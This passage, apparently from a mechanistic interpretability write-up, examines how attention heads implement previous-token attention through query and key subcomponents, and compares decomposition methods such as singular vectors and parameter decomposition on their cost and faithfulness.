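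Attention to the previous token relies on one pair, query subcomponent 316 and key subcomponent 329, each of which is causally important on more than 96% of tokens. Their interaction is strongest at short distances and appears in several heads. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query subcomponent had no noticeable effect.

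The heads share the mechanism that directs their attention, but they may copy different information. The subspaces that their OV matrices read overlapped as much as expected by chance or slightly less, when each direction was weighted by how much the data vary along it.

A subcomponent can also serve more than one purpose. In some decompositions, the experimenters saw signs that one subcomponent took part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether the input was strongly positive or strongly negative along the direction it read. Two pairs can share one slice of an attention head in the same way. This apparent double use in subcomponents was one reason the experimenters penalized those used frequently, and they say the penalty worked well enough in practice.

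### Cost and faithfulness

| Method | What it decomposes | Does it explain where heads attend? | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular vectors | One head's weights | Yes, with exact scores | Overlapping features and functions shared by heads |
| Autoencoder on attention outputs | What a layer's heads write | No | How attention patterns form |
| Multitoken transcoder | What a layer moves between tokens | No | How attention patterns form |
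| Query and key dictionaries | A layer's attention patterns | Approximately | What the heads copy |
| Independent subspaces | The residual stream at one layer | No | Which components use each subspace, and how |
| Parameter decomposition | All weights except the token embeddings and the output matrix | Approximately | What function the interacting subcomponents compute |

Singular vectors take the least computation, since they need only the weights and no training. The query and key dictionaries start with a table of every possible pair of query and key features. With 100,000 features on each side, a layer with 12 heads would need 120 billion entries before the mask could remove any. Parameter decomposition avoids that table, but it trains an extra network and repeatedly searches for damaging combinations. So far, researchers have applied this version only to a very small model.

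The singular vectors also reproduce each attention score exactly. So does the subspace method, because it only rotates the activations and groups their coordinates, but the other learned methods introduce some error. Exact scores don't show that the individual slices are the right units, because a matrix can be written as a sum of simple pieces in many ways. The learned methods need tests on the model to justify their units. Parameter decomposition has the strictest test, but its current results don't hold up under a determined search for failures.

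None of these studies seems to have compared its units with singular vectors in the same heads. The comparison should be fairly easy for parameter decomposition, because for a fixed distance between tokens, a head's subcomponent pairs add up to nearly the same QK matrix as its slices. If a strong slice matches one pair, we have good reason to treat the slice as a unit of the computation. If it mixes several pairs that are important on different inputs, the slice probably results from requiring slices to be at right angles.
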